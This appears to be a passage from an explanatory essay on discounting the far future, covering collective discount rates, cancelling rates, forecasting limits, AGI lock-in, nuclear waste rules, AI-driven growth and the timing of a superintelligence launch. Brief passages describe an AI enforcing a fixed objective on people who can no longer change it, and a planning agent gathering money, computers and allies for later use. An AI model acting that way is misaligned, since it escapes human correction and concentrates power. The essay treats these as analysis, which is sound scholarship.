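| Change in each period | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −6, +6 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| +2, −6, +3 | +2 | −0.25 | −1 |

In a society of only the people with γ = 0 and γ = 1, both want the change in the top row, but an objective that uses their average γ, 0.5, rejects it. Voting doesn't solve the problem either, because the majority preferences of all three people form a cycle. A majority prefers the top change to no change, a majority prefers the bottom change to the top one, and a majority prefers no change to the bottom one.

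Over long periods, the most patient people dominate any objective that adds up everyone's discounted values. Suppose a million people discount at 1% a year and one person discounts at 0.1%. For outcomes more than about 1,535 years away, that one person has more influence than all the others together. The arithmetic is the same as for an unknown hazard rate, but here nobody learns whose rate is correct as time passes. If the group resets everyone's weights to be equal each year, it will keep approving sacrifices for the distant future and then postponing them.

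In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) reply that a group can be time-consistent without following one person's preferences if it fixes its objective to a starting date. Each person's influence then changes in proportion to their discount factor raised to the power of the time elapsed. After one day, Patience has 0.8/1.3, or 62%, of the influence, and the couple waits as planned. After ten days, she has about 110 times as much influence as Constantine.

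They defend this with the example of twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly. A planner who weighed them equally again at 70 would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, which most people would consider unfair. A planner who considered everything since the inheritance would leave Bertha's savings alone.

Jackson and Yariv also asked volunteers to choose for groups of people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the volunteers favoured the present in a way that suggested inconsistency, and fewer than 2% were consistent. Millner and Heal object that the volunteers never got to reconsider a plan partway through. The experiment shows that the volunteers valued the same delay differently when it came later, but not that they would have abandoned a plan.

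The twins are a poor model for an objective that must last for millennia, because they are both present throughout. Millner and Heal's other example is a country with enough oil for many generations. Each generation has its own mixture of patient and impatient citizens, and will probably decide for itself how much to extract. Fixing the objective to the founders' preferences would keep the plan consistent over time, but people in the year 5000 would be governed by the preferences of the most patient founders. Updating the objective for each generation would respect the people then alive, but no generation could rely on the next to continue its plan.

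Millner and Heal describe a consistent alternative that adds up the lifetime welfare of everyone ever born. People's impatience still affects how they value the years of their own lives, but separate fixed weights determine how much each generation counts. A designer could make those weights equal, apart from an adjustment for the risk of extinction. The objective would then not take into account people's views on how much later generations matter, and each generation would have to accept this while it controlled the oil. An AI system could enforce the plan against a generation that refused, but only if that generation could no longer change the system's objective.

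## How far ahead present actions have predictable effects

People could follow a plan for ten thousand years and still achieve nothing, because something else would have produced the same result anyway or undone it. If nobody can foresee how today's choices will affect people in the year 12,000, a planner who gives those people full weight will make much the same choices as one who ignores them. The discount rate would then matter only for the period in which actions have foreseeable effects.

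### When later events cancel an action

Tarsney models this worry in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He considers actions meant to bring about a lasting better state of the world, such as adopting a new constitution or preventing extinction. Later events can end the effect of such an action in two ways. The better state may end, as when a later government tears up the constitution. Or the better state would have come about anyway, as when other reformers would have passed the same constitution forty years later.

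The cancelling rate, r, is the yearly rate of such events. If r is constant, the chance that an action still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt), and the difference lasts 1/r years on average, or 1,000 years when r is 0.1%. At that rate, a planner with a δ of zero should value an improvement that can be cancelled the same as a planner with a δ of 0.1% would value a permanent one.

The rates of the two kinds of event add up to a single cancelling rate. Suppose a campaign gets a good law passed. The law has a 0.1% chance of repeal each year, and without the campaign, parliament would have had a 2% chance of passing it each year. The cancelling rate is 2.1%, so the campaign makes a difference for only 48 years on average, although the law lasts for a thousand on average. Tarsney suspects that the cancelling rate is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction,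 because people can more easily undo a reform or achieve it later. Even extinction might not be final, since another intelligent species could evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, but he assumes that this happens at most once in a million years.

To see how low the rate has to be, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Health programmes such as vitamin A supplements would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is research to reduce the risk of extinction, for which he counts only benefits more than a thousand years from now. He makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that if humanity spent all its working time for a thousand years on survival, its chance of lasting that long would rise by only one percentage point. The $1 million buys 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours people will work in that period, so it raises the chance by 2×10⁻¹⁴.

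If Earth then supports six billion years of healthy life per year, each year that the difference lasts is worth

6×10⁹ × 2×10⁻¹⁴ = 0.00012 years of healthy life,

or about an hour. To match the health programmes, the difference has to last some 83 million years on average, which requires a cancelling rate of about 0.0000012% a year. With less cautious inputs, the research needs far less persistence. If the money raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the Solar System later supports a hundred times as much welfare, each year is worth 60 years of healthy life. The break-even rate is then 0.6% a year.

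Settling other stars also makes a large difference. Tarsney keeps the cautious inputs but assumes that people expand at a tenth of the speed of light and that 300 million live around each star. The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, and the break-even rate is 0.0135%, which corresponds to an average persistence of 7,400 years. The table shows how many years of healthy life $1 million of research provides in each case, compared with 10,000 from the health programmes.

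| Cancelling rate per year | Average persistence | Earth only, cautious inputs | Solar System, less cautious inputs | Other stars, cautious inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.012 | 6,000 | 0.012 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.12 | 60,000 | 3.4 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 1.2 | 600,000 | 33,000 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 12 | 6 million | 330 million |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 120 | 60 million | 470 billion |

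At 0.1% a year, research does better than the health programmes only with the less cautious inputs. In the last column, a tenfold cut in the cancelling rate can multiply the value of research by ten thousand, because the difference lasts long enough to affect many more stars.

Nobody knows the cancelling rate, and averaging over the possibilities favours research, just as an unknown hazard rate favours distant benefits. Suppose a planner thinks there is one chance in a thousand that people will settle other stars and, if they do, one chance in a thousand that the rate is as low as 0.0001%. Together these make a one-in-a-million chance, so the 470 billion years of healthy life expected in that case count as 470,000, or 47 times what the health programmes provide. But the chance that the money actually produces the far-future benefit is about 2×10⁻²⁰. Tarsney concludes that longtermism passes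 his test for people willing to act on such tiny chances, but may not pass it for others. He also suggests planning for thousands or millions of years rather than billions. In the settlement case, with a rate of 0.001%, 99% of the far-future value arrives within about a million years.

### Discounting for ignorance

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses a discount rate of 2% a year for a similar reason. He wants to know whether faster science does more good than harm, given that it may help people build biological weapons. The historical record is a guide only while the world keeps working roughly as it does now, a condition he calls an epistemic regime. He assumes that the regime has a fixed chance of ending each year and that, once it ends, expected welfare no longer depends on whether science was faster. Welfare after that point therefore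 cancels out when he compares the two policies, even though the people living then matter as much as anyone.

Clancy builds the 2% from a 1.6% yearly chance of AI that transforms society, 0.08% for extinction from other causes and 0.3% for a major break in economic trends. He also derives much lower rates, from 0.05% to 0.7%, from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and people with good forecasting records debated long-run dangers. He considers those rates too low, partly because the tournament's forecasts stopped at 2100 and covered only some of the ways the world might change. The choice of rate hardly affects a ten-year policy, but an effect ten thousand years away gets a weight of about 2×10⁻⁸⁸ at 2% and 0.007 at 0.05%.

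This method works for actions that don't affect how the regime ends, such as a change in sales tax. It fails for actions that might cause or prevent an extinction, because their effects on everyone who would have lived afterwards no longer cancel. Clancy drops the assumption when he adds extinction to his model, and the answer depends on whose forecasts he uses. The specialists' forecasts in the tournament implied a yearly risk of extinction from engineered diseases about 140 times as high as the generalists' forecasts did. In one version of the model, with the specialists' figures, faster science is harmful if the long-run future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. With the generalists' figures, it is harmful only if the future is worth vastly more than that.

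Ignorance can also reduce the weight of distant effects without any sudden break. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, borrows a formula from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Before seeing a forecast, a planner thinks an action is as likely to do harm as good, with a typical size of effect σ. The forecast has a typical error of ε. When both follow the familiar bell curve, the planner's best estimate is the forecast multiplied by

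D = 1/(1 + ε²/σ²).

If the error is as large as the effects themselves, the planner should count half of the predicted effect. If it is ten times as large, the planner should count about 1%. When ε² grows in proportion to the delay, D has the hyperbolic form 1/(1+kd). When errors compound, as they do in weather forecasts, D eventually falls exponentially. A planner can therefore discount heavily for ignorance about politics and hardly at all for ignorance about an asteroid's orbit, which a single discount rate would not allow.

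### How many choices have foreseeable distant effects

Thorstad argues that few decisions have expected long-term benefits larger than all their short-term effects, partly because the effects of most actions fade. Economists who compared heavily and lightly bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam half a century later found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Researchers have found some lasting effects, such as lower trust in the parts of Africa that the slave trade hit hardest, but these are rare and often disputed. The slave trade's immediate harm was also enormous.

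Effects that do last may be impossible to judge in advance. The Roman destruction of Carthage probably changed the course of Western history, but even now it is hard to say whether for the better. People can also choose only among options they have thought of. Perhaps treating seventeen particular children for blindness, on exactly the right days, would improve the next thousand years. A donor with $5,000 has no way of finding those children, so that option doesn't help her.

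Thorstad allows exceptions, and his main example is the Space Guard Survey. This set of projects, funded by the US Congress, found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. Astronomers can calculate asteroids' paths far ahead, and knowing them is unlikely to do as much harm as good. Thorstad assumes one impact every 600,000 years, a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would cause extinction, and at least 10¹³ future lives. He calculates a cost of about $7 per expected life. But his assumptions give only about 1,700 expected lives over a century, or $42,000 each, compared with $4,000 for bednets. The survey's cost per life would match that of bednets if there were about 10¹⁴ future lives, and would be much lower on larger estimates, provided that a warning would enable people to survive.

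In a talk on the paper, Thorstad accepts that longtermism is probably true of a philanthropist who can fund any cause. The philanthropist needs only one project with large, foreseeable long-term benefits, even though most projects have none. A health minister choosing between two hospitals has far fewer options and is much less likely to find such a project.

*Is the far future irrelevant for moral decision making* summarises a different objection, by Lundgren and Kudlek (2024), that counting the far future doesn't change what people should do in practice. Abolishing slavery was right because of its immediate benefits, and reducing existential risk is urgent for the sake of people alive now and the next few generations. This is true of many decisions, but not all. In the earlier hypothetical, $1 billion could save 250,000 people with bednets or lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000.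 Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the second option saves 80,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the bednets. Counting another 20 billion people from the next few generations, it saves 280,000, slightly more than the bednets. If the far future counts too, the second option is better by a huge margin.

### What forecasting records show

There is very little direct evidence about long-range forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions "declined toward chance five years out", though Tarsney notes that it stayed significantly above chance. Tarsney also cites a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who concluded that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses. In his 2019 survey of the field, Luke Muehlhauser counted any forecast of ten years or more as long-range and found many too vague to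 score. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead.

Thorstad finds that forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead have a mixed record. He cites, among other studies, Richard Albright's 2002 review of a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. Thorstad adds that welfare is harder to predict than any single number. Someone might estimate fairly well how many malaria deaths a supply of bednets will prevent, but not how the nets will affect population, growth and public services over centuries.

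Extrapolating from these records to ten thousand years is mostly guesswork. A forecast that lost half its remaining value every 30 years would keep about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of its original value after ten thousand years. But the loss need not continue at the same pace, and some processes, such as the decay of plutonium, are about as predictable ten thousand years ahead as ten years ahead.

### Whether better planners could see further

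A long-term planning agent might be much better at forecasting than people. Some computer scientists doubt that this would give it much advantage over people who use AI tools with short horizons, because many systems become unpredictable after a certain time, however skilled the forecaster. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every five years. If the agent's starting data were a thousand times as precise as people's, it could forecast about 50 years further ahead with the same accuracy, because errors take about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. Data a million times as precise would add about a century. Forecasting ten thousand years further ahead would require data about 10⁶⁰² times as precise.

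However, an agent doesn't have to predict the whole future to influence it. Money, computers and allies are useful in most possible futures, so it can acquire them now and decide later how to use them. It can also revise its plan as events unfold, and a small advantage in each short-term decision may add up to a large one. Unlike the weather, technology and wealth have grown over long periods instead of fluctuating around a fixed level.

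Tarsney imagines a person with ordinary powers who knows the objective chances of every outcome of every available action. That person could write a book of instructions for world leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. He concludes that the main obstacle to improving the far future is ignorance rather than a lack of power. Better forecasters could therefore do more, but the doubling errors suggest that even a very capable agent would remain far from knowing all these chances.

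The essay *Against long term thinking* uses the game kalah to argue for planning over decades. Players move stones around a small board for 20 to 30 moves, and there is often a large prize at the end. Its author wrote a program that at first searched four or five moves ahead, and people beat it by planning for the final prize. When the program could search seven or eight moves ahead, it won every game and usually took the final prize, although its search didn't reach the end until late in the game. The points available within eight moves tended to go to whichever player controlled the board, and the program recalculated its plan at every turn.

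The essay criticizes the Long Now Foundation, which began in 1996 with plans for a clock and a library. The foundation writes the year as 01996 and wants to "foster responsibility in the framework of the next 10,000 years". The essay argues that this timescale is 100 to 200 times too long. It recommends looking 10 to 100 years ahead, because the arrival of strong AI in that period will largely determine who has control afterwards.

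One program playing one game is weak evidence about how a civilisation should plan. Planning over a short horizon works in kalah because the moves that win points soon also win control later. A government that counted only the next century when designing a nuclear waste store might choose canisters that last barely longer than that. The essay accepts that longer horizons would be justified for something that affects the distant future differently from the near future, and nuclear waste seems to qualify. If the coming century does decide who has control for a very long time, the weight given to later centuries also affects how much risk and delay people should accept in getting that decision right.

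### Whether AI could make outcomes last

Very capable AI could also lower the cancelling rate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, would make extreme lock-in technically possible. Lock-in means that a state of the world, once reached, persists for a very long time. Past regimes changed when rulers died, foreign powers intervened, or changes in technology or society favoured new values. Finnveden and colleagues claim that institutions run by AGI could competently pursue a chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

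Part of the argument is that digital systems can keep many copies of a text and restore any damaged part by majority vote. Suppose each of 21 copies has a 1% chance per year of getting a bit wrong, errors are independent, and a program repairs the copies every year. A bit is lost only if at least 11 copies get it wrong in the same year, and the chance of that is about 3×10⁻¹⁷ per year. For a one-megabyte constitution, the chance of any lasting error in ten thousand years is about one in 400,000.

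Even with a perfect copy of a constitution, courts must decide how it applies to new technologies. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that people could also preserve minds, either detailed emulations of human brains or specially designed AI systems, and ask them how the original values apply to new cases. The institution would then carry out those judgements and protect itself against attack.

Lock-in could greatly reduce the cancelling rate. Suppose a reform faces a cancelling rate of 2% a year, with a 1% chance that lock-in reduces the rate to 0.0001% a year after 30 years. The reform has a 55% chance of still making a difference at that point. Its expected persistence is about 5,500 years, compared with 50 years if lock-in is impossible.

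William MacAskill extended the argument in 2025, in work for the research group Forethought on what he calls persistent path-dependence. He argues that events this century could have lasting effects even if none of them causes human extinction. Possible causes include AI-run institutions, rulers who don't age, successors designed to hold particular values, and concentrated power that no rival can challenge.

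One objection is that lock-in may be possible without being likely. Independent copies protect against random damage, but not against a war that destroys them all or an opponent who deliberately changes them. Several powerful groups might also prevent each other from locking anything in. *Weak point in “most important century”*, a Cold Takes post, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of its writer's own case that this century is unusually important, and calls his earlier discussion of it hand-wavy.

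Even when a planner can predict that an outcome will be permanent, they may not be able to predict whether it will be good. If people in 1700 had been able to lock in their values, slavery might still be legal almost everywhere. A planner who can't tell whether a change is a good reform or a mistake gains nothing in expectation from making it permanent, because permanence would preserve either one. Thorstad's point about Carthage applies here too. The planner might do better to keep decisions reversible, and successfully preventing premature lock-in could itself have very long-lasting effects.

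### Rules for nuclear waste

American regulators faced these questions when they set a legal standard for Yucca Mountain, a proposed underground store for nuclear waste in Nevada. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the radiation dose to a person living nearby to 15 millirem a year for the next ten thousand years, compared with the 300 millirem or so that Americans receive each year from natural sources. The EPA chose ten thousand years partly because other American waste rules used that period and partly because forecasts become more uncertain further ahead.

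But Congress had told the EPA to follow the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, which saw no scientific reason to limit the assessment to ten thousand years. The Academy had reported in 1995 that the highest radiation doses might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years later, once the waste canisters had failed, and it considered the geology stable enough for an assessment covering about a million years. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the ten-thousand-year limit because it conflicted with those findings.

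The EPA's revised 2008 rule kept the radiation limit of 15 millirem for the first ten thousand years and added a limit of 100 millirem from then until a million years from now. The agency, which had originally proposed 350 millirem for the later period, argued that projections so far ahead deserve less confidence and that 100 millirem matched international recommendations for protecting the public.

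If the looser limit meant that later people's exposure mattered less, it would count 15% as much as earlier people's. A discount rate of about 0.02% a year would also bring the weight down to 15% by year 10,000, but the rule then keeps the weight at that level for the remaining 990,000 years. The EPA's appeal to uncertainty is a poor justification for the change, because the rule compares each limit with an average dose across many simulated futures, which already includes the chance that the true dose is much higher or lower. Uncertainty is a better reason to doubt the average than to allow it to be nearly seven times as high.

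The simulations cover changes in geology, climate and the canisters, all of which scientists can model to some extent. For society, the rule uses fixed assumptions instead of predictions. The applicant must assume that people near the site will have the same technology and biology as today, and will eat and drink like the present residents of the Amargosa Valley. The rule also sets a single standard scenario for future drilling, because nobody can estimate how likely drilling is. The store has never opened. If it did, a cure for cancer could make its dose limits unnecessarily strict, or people who had forgotten what was there could dig a mine through it and make the limits useless.

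## How AI-driven growth changes the discount rate

The Yucca Mountain rules assume that people's way of life won't change. If AI speeds up economic growth, later people could be thousands of times richer and would benefit much less than we would from extra goods. In the Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg, faster growth (g) therefore raises the discount rate on consumption (r). Some researchers have predicted that AI able to do all human work would raise growth to 30% a year or more. With η = 1.5 and δ = 0.1%, the discount rate is 3.1% when growth is 2%, and about 45% when growth is 30%. At 45%, an extra $1,000 is worth about $11 today if it arrives in ten years, and about a tenth of a cent if it arrives in thirty.

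The g in this equation is growth per person. If the population grew as fast as output, for example because people created billions of digital minds, the average person would be no richer and the growth term would be zero. If instead g were high but nearly all the new income went to the owners of AI systems, an extra $1,000 would still be worth a lot to someone whose own income hadn't risen.

### Why fast growth has to end

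Neither 30% nor 2% annual growth can continue for anything like ten thousand years. Holden Karnofsky, the writer of Cold Takes, points out that 8,200 years of 2% growth would multiply output by about 3×10⁷⁰, more than the number of atoms in our galaxy. The economist Robin Hanson made the argument earlier. At 30% growth, output would grow by the same factor in about 620 years.

An economy can create value without using more matter, for example by producing better poems, but growth on this scale would eventually require each atom in the galaxy to support an economy larger than today's world economy. Settling other galaxies wouldn't help for long. Nothing travels faster than light, so the resources within reach grow at most with the cube of time. That limits growth to 0.3% a year after a thousand years of expansion and 0.03% after ten thousand.

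### A steep curve that becomes almost flat

Suppose consumption per person grows at 30% a year for thirty years, which makes people about 8,100 times richer, and then stops growing. The table compares the resulting weights with those for 2% growth that never ends. Both cases use η = 1.5 and a combined 0.1% a year for δ and the hazard rate.

| Years ahead | Extra consumption, 30% growth for 30 years | Extra consumption, 2% growth forever | Welfare |
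|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 1.3×10⁻⁶ | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 1.2×10⁻⁶ | 0.045 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 3×10⁻¹⁴ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 6×10⁻¹¹ | 2×10⁻¹³⁵ | 4.5×10⁻⁵ |

In the fast-growth case, the weight on consumption falls sharply within thirty years and then hardly changes for centuries, because only δ and the hazard rate still reduce it. If people end up M times as rich as we are, growth has divided the weight on their consumption by M^η, whether it took thirty years or three thousand. The year 10,000 therefore gets far more weight after a short burst of extreme growth than under modest growth that never ends.

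The weight also depends on whether the growth happens and lasts. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people a thousand years from now are only as rich as we are, perhaps after a collapse. The expected weight on their consumption rises from 5×10⁻⁷ to about 0.004, nearly all of it from the 1% case. As with Weitzman's unknown discount rate, the case with the least discounting dominates the average. A planner who expects great wealth therefore has little reason to leave later people more goods in general, but may have good reason to store seeds or tools that would help them after a collapse.

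The growth term doesn't apply to lives or welfare. Suppose a regulator values preventing a death today at $10 million. If the regulator discounted that sum at 45% for thirty years, preventing a death in 2056 would be worth about $13 today. This calculation wrongly keeps the dollar value of a life fixed while people become 8,100 times richer. An extra dollar would then be worth about 730,000 times less to them, so if their lives are as good as ours, preventing a death would be worth about $7.3 trillion in their money. Discounted at 45%, that comes to $9.7 million today, 3% less than the value of preventing a death now.

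### What interest rates reveal about expected AI

If investors expected growth to reach 30%, interest rates should rise before growth reached that level. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) points out that people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which raises the real (after-inflation) interest rate. People who expect extinction also have less reason to save, so expecting either outcome from AI should raise real rates. With η = 1 and δ = 1%, growth of 1% implies a real rate of 2%, while growth of 30% implies 31%.

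Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the same period. They measured real rates mainly from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and used forecasts from 89 countries for a wider comparison. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, and by 0.53 points on average. If that average held at much higher growth rates, 30% growth would imply a real rate of about 16%.

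However, expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, which many other things also affect. The draft's test of cause and effect, based on new patents, was also unfinished. Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individual lifespans for their evidence on extinction. A new AIDS treatment in Malawi led people to save more and spend more on education. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

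At the end of 2022, the ten-year real interest rate was 1.6% in the United States and −0.2% in Britain. In the online post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Interest rates can be low even if investors give transformative AI a substantial probability. The payout from a 30-year bond is worth almost nothing to its owner if extreme growth or extinction arrives well before the bond matures. If investors gave those outcomes a combined chance of 20%, the bond's price should fall by about 20%, but that would raise its annual yield by only 0.7 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise it by 2.3 points. For the yield to reach 31%, investors would have to be nearly certain that growth will take off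 soon.

Extreme growth might also not raise interest rates much. Chow and colleagues discuss work by the economist Philip Trammell, who shows that new goods could keep extra money valuable however rich people become. A rich man in 1800 couldn't buy antibiotics at any price, and would have had good reason to save if he had known they were coming. People may also care mainly about how their income compares with other people's, in which case an extra dollar doesn't become less valuable when everyone gets richer. And people who are unsure whether they will share in the growth may save more in case they don't. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth isn't a single thing. If new goods do keep extra money valuable, a planner shouldn't discount consumption at 45% either.

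Competition for wealth could also raise interest rates, apart from growth or extinction risk. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that when AI replaces workers, richer households will control more of the automated labour, so households compete for wealth beforehand. In his model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% before the technology arrives, compared with about 3% without this competition. An investor couldn't tell from such rates how much of the rise came from expected growth and how much from competition for wealth.

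Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, examined 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 on which five companies released new AI models. Yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around these dates, and were still lower 15 trading days later. In their simple model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth, a lower chance of extinction, a lower chance of unlimited abundance, or some mixture of these. Bond prices can't be used to tell extinction from unlimited abundance, because saved money would be useless in either case. Fifteen dates is a small sample, and the estimate is valid only if other economic news did not tend to arrive at the same time.

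### Growth against the risk of extinction

A planner may also have to decide how much extinction risk to accept for the sake of growth. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner chooses how long to run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

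Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and switching it off ends both the growth and the risk. Running it for one more year makes people 10% richer in every later year, but carries a 1% chance that they lose all those years. They should keep running it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

Suppose a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. If η = 1, people reach the stopping point and switch off the AI after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have accepted a 33% risk of extinction. If η = 2, they stop after four and a half years and a risk of about 4%. The stopping point doesn't depend on how patient the planner is (δ), because the extra wealth and the possible loss both extend over all later years.

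Bostrom adds that the planner should accept much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. The planner is then risking lives to save lives, and an extra year of life doesn't lose value just because people are already rich.

Growth could also make people safer. Chow and colleagues describe a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which society can invest in consumption or in reducing the risk of death. The risk of extinction rises at first, because poorer people prefer more consumption, then falls as people get richer, gain little from consuming more, and spend more on safety. Trammell found a similar pattern in a model with a fixed path of growth. On this view, faster growth may improve the chance of long-run survival by shortening the dangerous period, even if it raises the risk in the near term.

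Whether faster growth lowers the total risk to civilisation depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose civilisation faces a 0.1% yearly risk from existing weapons during a certain stage of development. Passing through that stage in 100 years instead of 200 lowers the total risk from about 18% to about 10%. But if each new invention carries its own risk, people face the same inventions either way, and faster growth leaves them less time to make each one safe.

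### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's own model asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. It counts only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left to live on average, and he assumes that a successful launch would let them live for another 1,400 years on average, by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death at roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old. A failed launch kills everybody. If the probability of failure is x, launching immediately increases life expectancy, compared with never launching, when

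(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x has to be below about 97%. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% threshold also depends on giving a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as next year. If people discount their own future years at 3%, the 1,400 years are worth 33 years now and the 40 years are worth 18, so the threshold falls to 44%.

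Of course, people can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk of failure is p₀ now and shrinks at a continuous rate s. If people die at a yearly rate m₀ before launch and m₁ after it, and discount at ρ, Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the best delay is 8.8 years without discounting and 15.3 years at a 3% discount rate. Discounting makes the extra centuries less valuable, while a failed launch would still cost people the next few decades, which keep most of their weight. An impatient person therefore has more reason to wait for a safer launch.

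The effect can reverse when life after a successful launch is better as well as longer. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to the same initial risk and rate of safety progress.

| Quality of life after launch, compared with now | Best delay without discounting | Best delay at 3% | Risk of failure at launch, at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 8.8 years | 15.3 years | 23% |
| 1.5 times as good | 8.6 years | 8.4 years | 32% |
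| Twice as good | 8.5 years | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Ten times as good | 8.3 years | 0.5 years | 49% |

If life after launch would be ten times as good, each year of waiting postpones a large improvement, which matters most to an impatient person. Without discounting, the quality of life after launch hardly affects the decision to wait, because people expect to enjoy the improvement for centuries whenever it begins. A better life can also justify only a limited amount of risk. With safety improving at 5% a year and a 3% discount rate, waiting is better if the current risk is above about 52%, however good life after launch would be.

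In this model, if the initial risk is 50% and people don't discount the future, they launch once the risk has fallen to 32%. If safety keeps improving as expected, the best remaining delay gets a year shorter with each year that passes. Repeating the calculation every year therefore wouldn't postpone the launch forever, although some critics have worried that each year's population would choose the same delay again. Bostrom sees a danger of endless delay if decision-makers discount hyperbolically, or if the people in charge are always young enough to prefer waiting.

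Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. He expects researchers to make the fastest progress just after they have built a system they could deploy, because they can then study it directly. In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects, or become permanent.

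A pause can also add risk from systems already in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of when to pause AI development, considers a laboratory that pauses and then resumes the same path. If what the laboratory learns during a twelve-month pause reduces the risk from its current systems at a rate of 5% a month, the pause adds as much risk as nine months at the initial level. The pause makes a catastrophe less likely overall only if the knowledge gained later prevents more risk than the pause added.

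The choice to count only existing people has a larger effect than any of these details. In the earlier *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety matters much more than speed. We can see the difference by replacing the individual death rate in his new formula with an extinction rate. If civilisation faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction without superintelligence and 0.001% after a successful launch, the best delay is about 64 years instead of 8.8, and the risk at launch is 2% instead of 32%. These figures assume the same initial risk and safety progress, and no discounting.

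Even modest concern for later generations would change the result. In the original calculation, people who wait 8.8 years have a life expectancy of 774 years. If they gave up a tenth of that, they could wait about 22 years and halve the risk at launch to 16%.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and considers people's well-being but not most of their preferences. Many people want humanity to continue and would refuse a large risk of extinction even for a thousand extra years of life. Haggstrom also criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

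Bostrom has replied to similar criticisms that he doesn't endorse the view that only existing people matter, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. He adds that governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but governments also don't normally accept a one-in-three risk of extinction to benefit their present citizens.

Other critics have compared a 97% risk that everyone dies with a plan to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same in both cases. Almost everyone would find the plan horrifying, yet the risk is worse for humanity's future because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom answers that the 97% threshold marks when launching would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. He also thinks killing people by lottery may be morally different from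 allowing technology to develop, even if the expected results are the same.

Critics have also asked why people should depend on superintelligence for longer lives when ordinary medicine might provide them. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would be a reason to wait longer. In his formula, if medical progress raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, the best delay without discounting would increase from 8.8 years to about 19.

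## How patience changes saving, waiting and bargaining

Bostrom's models have a single planner who decides for everybody. In practice, agents with different discount rates own separate resources, lend to each other, trade and compete. A very patient agent can gain a lot from the others' impatience, though in some situations the others gain from its patience instead.

### Who ends up owning the capital

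Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that society would eventually divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient households that own none. Robert Becker confirmed this in a formal model in 1980.

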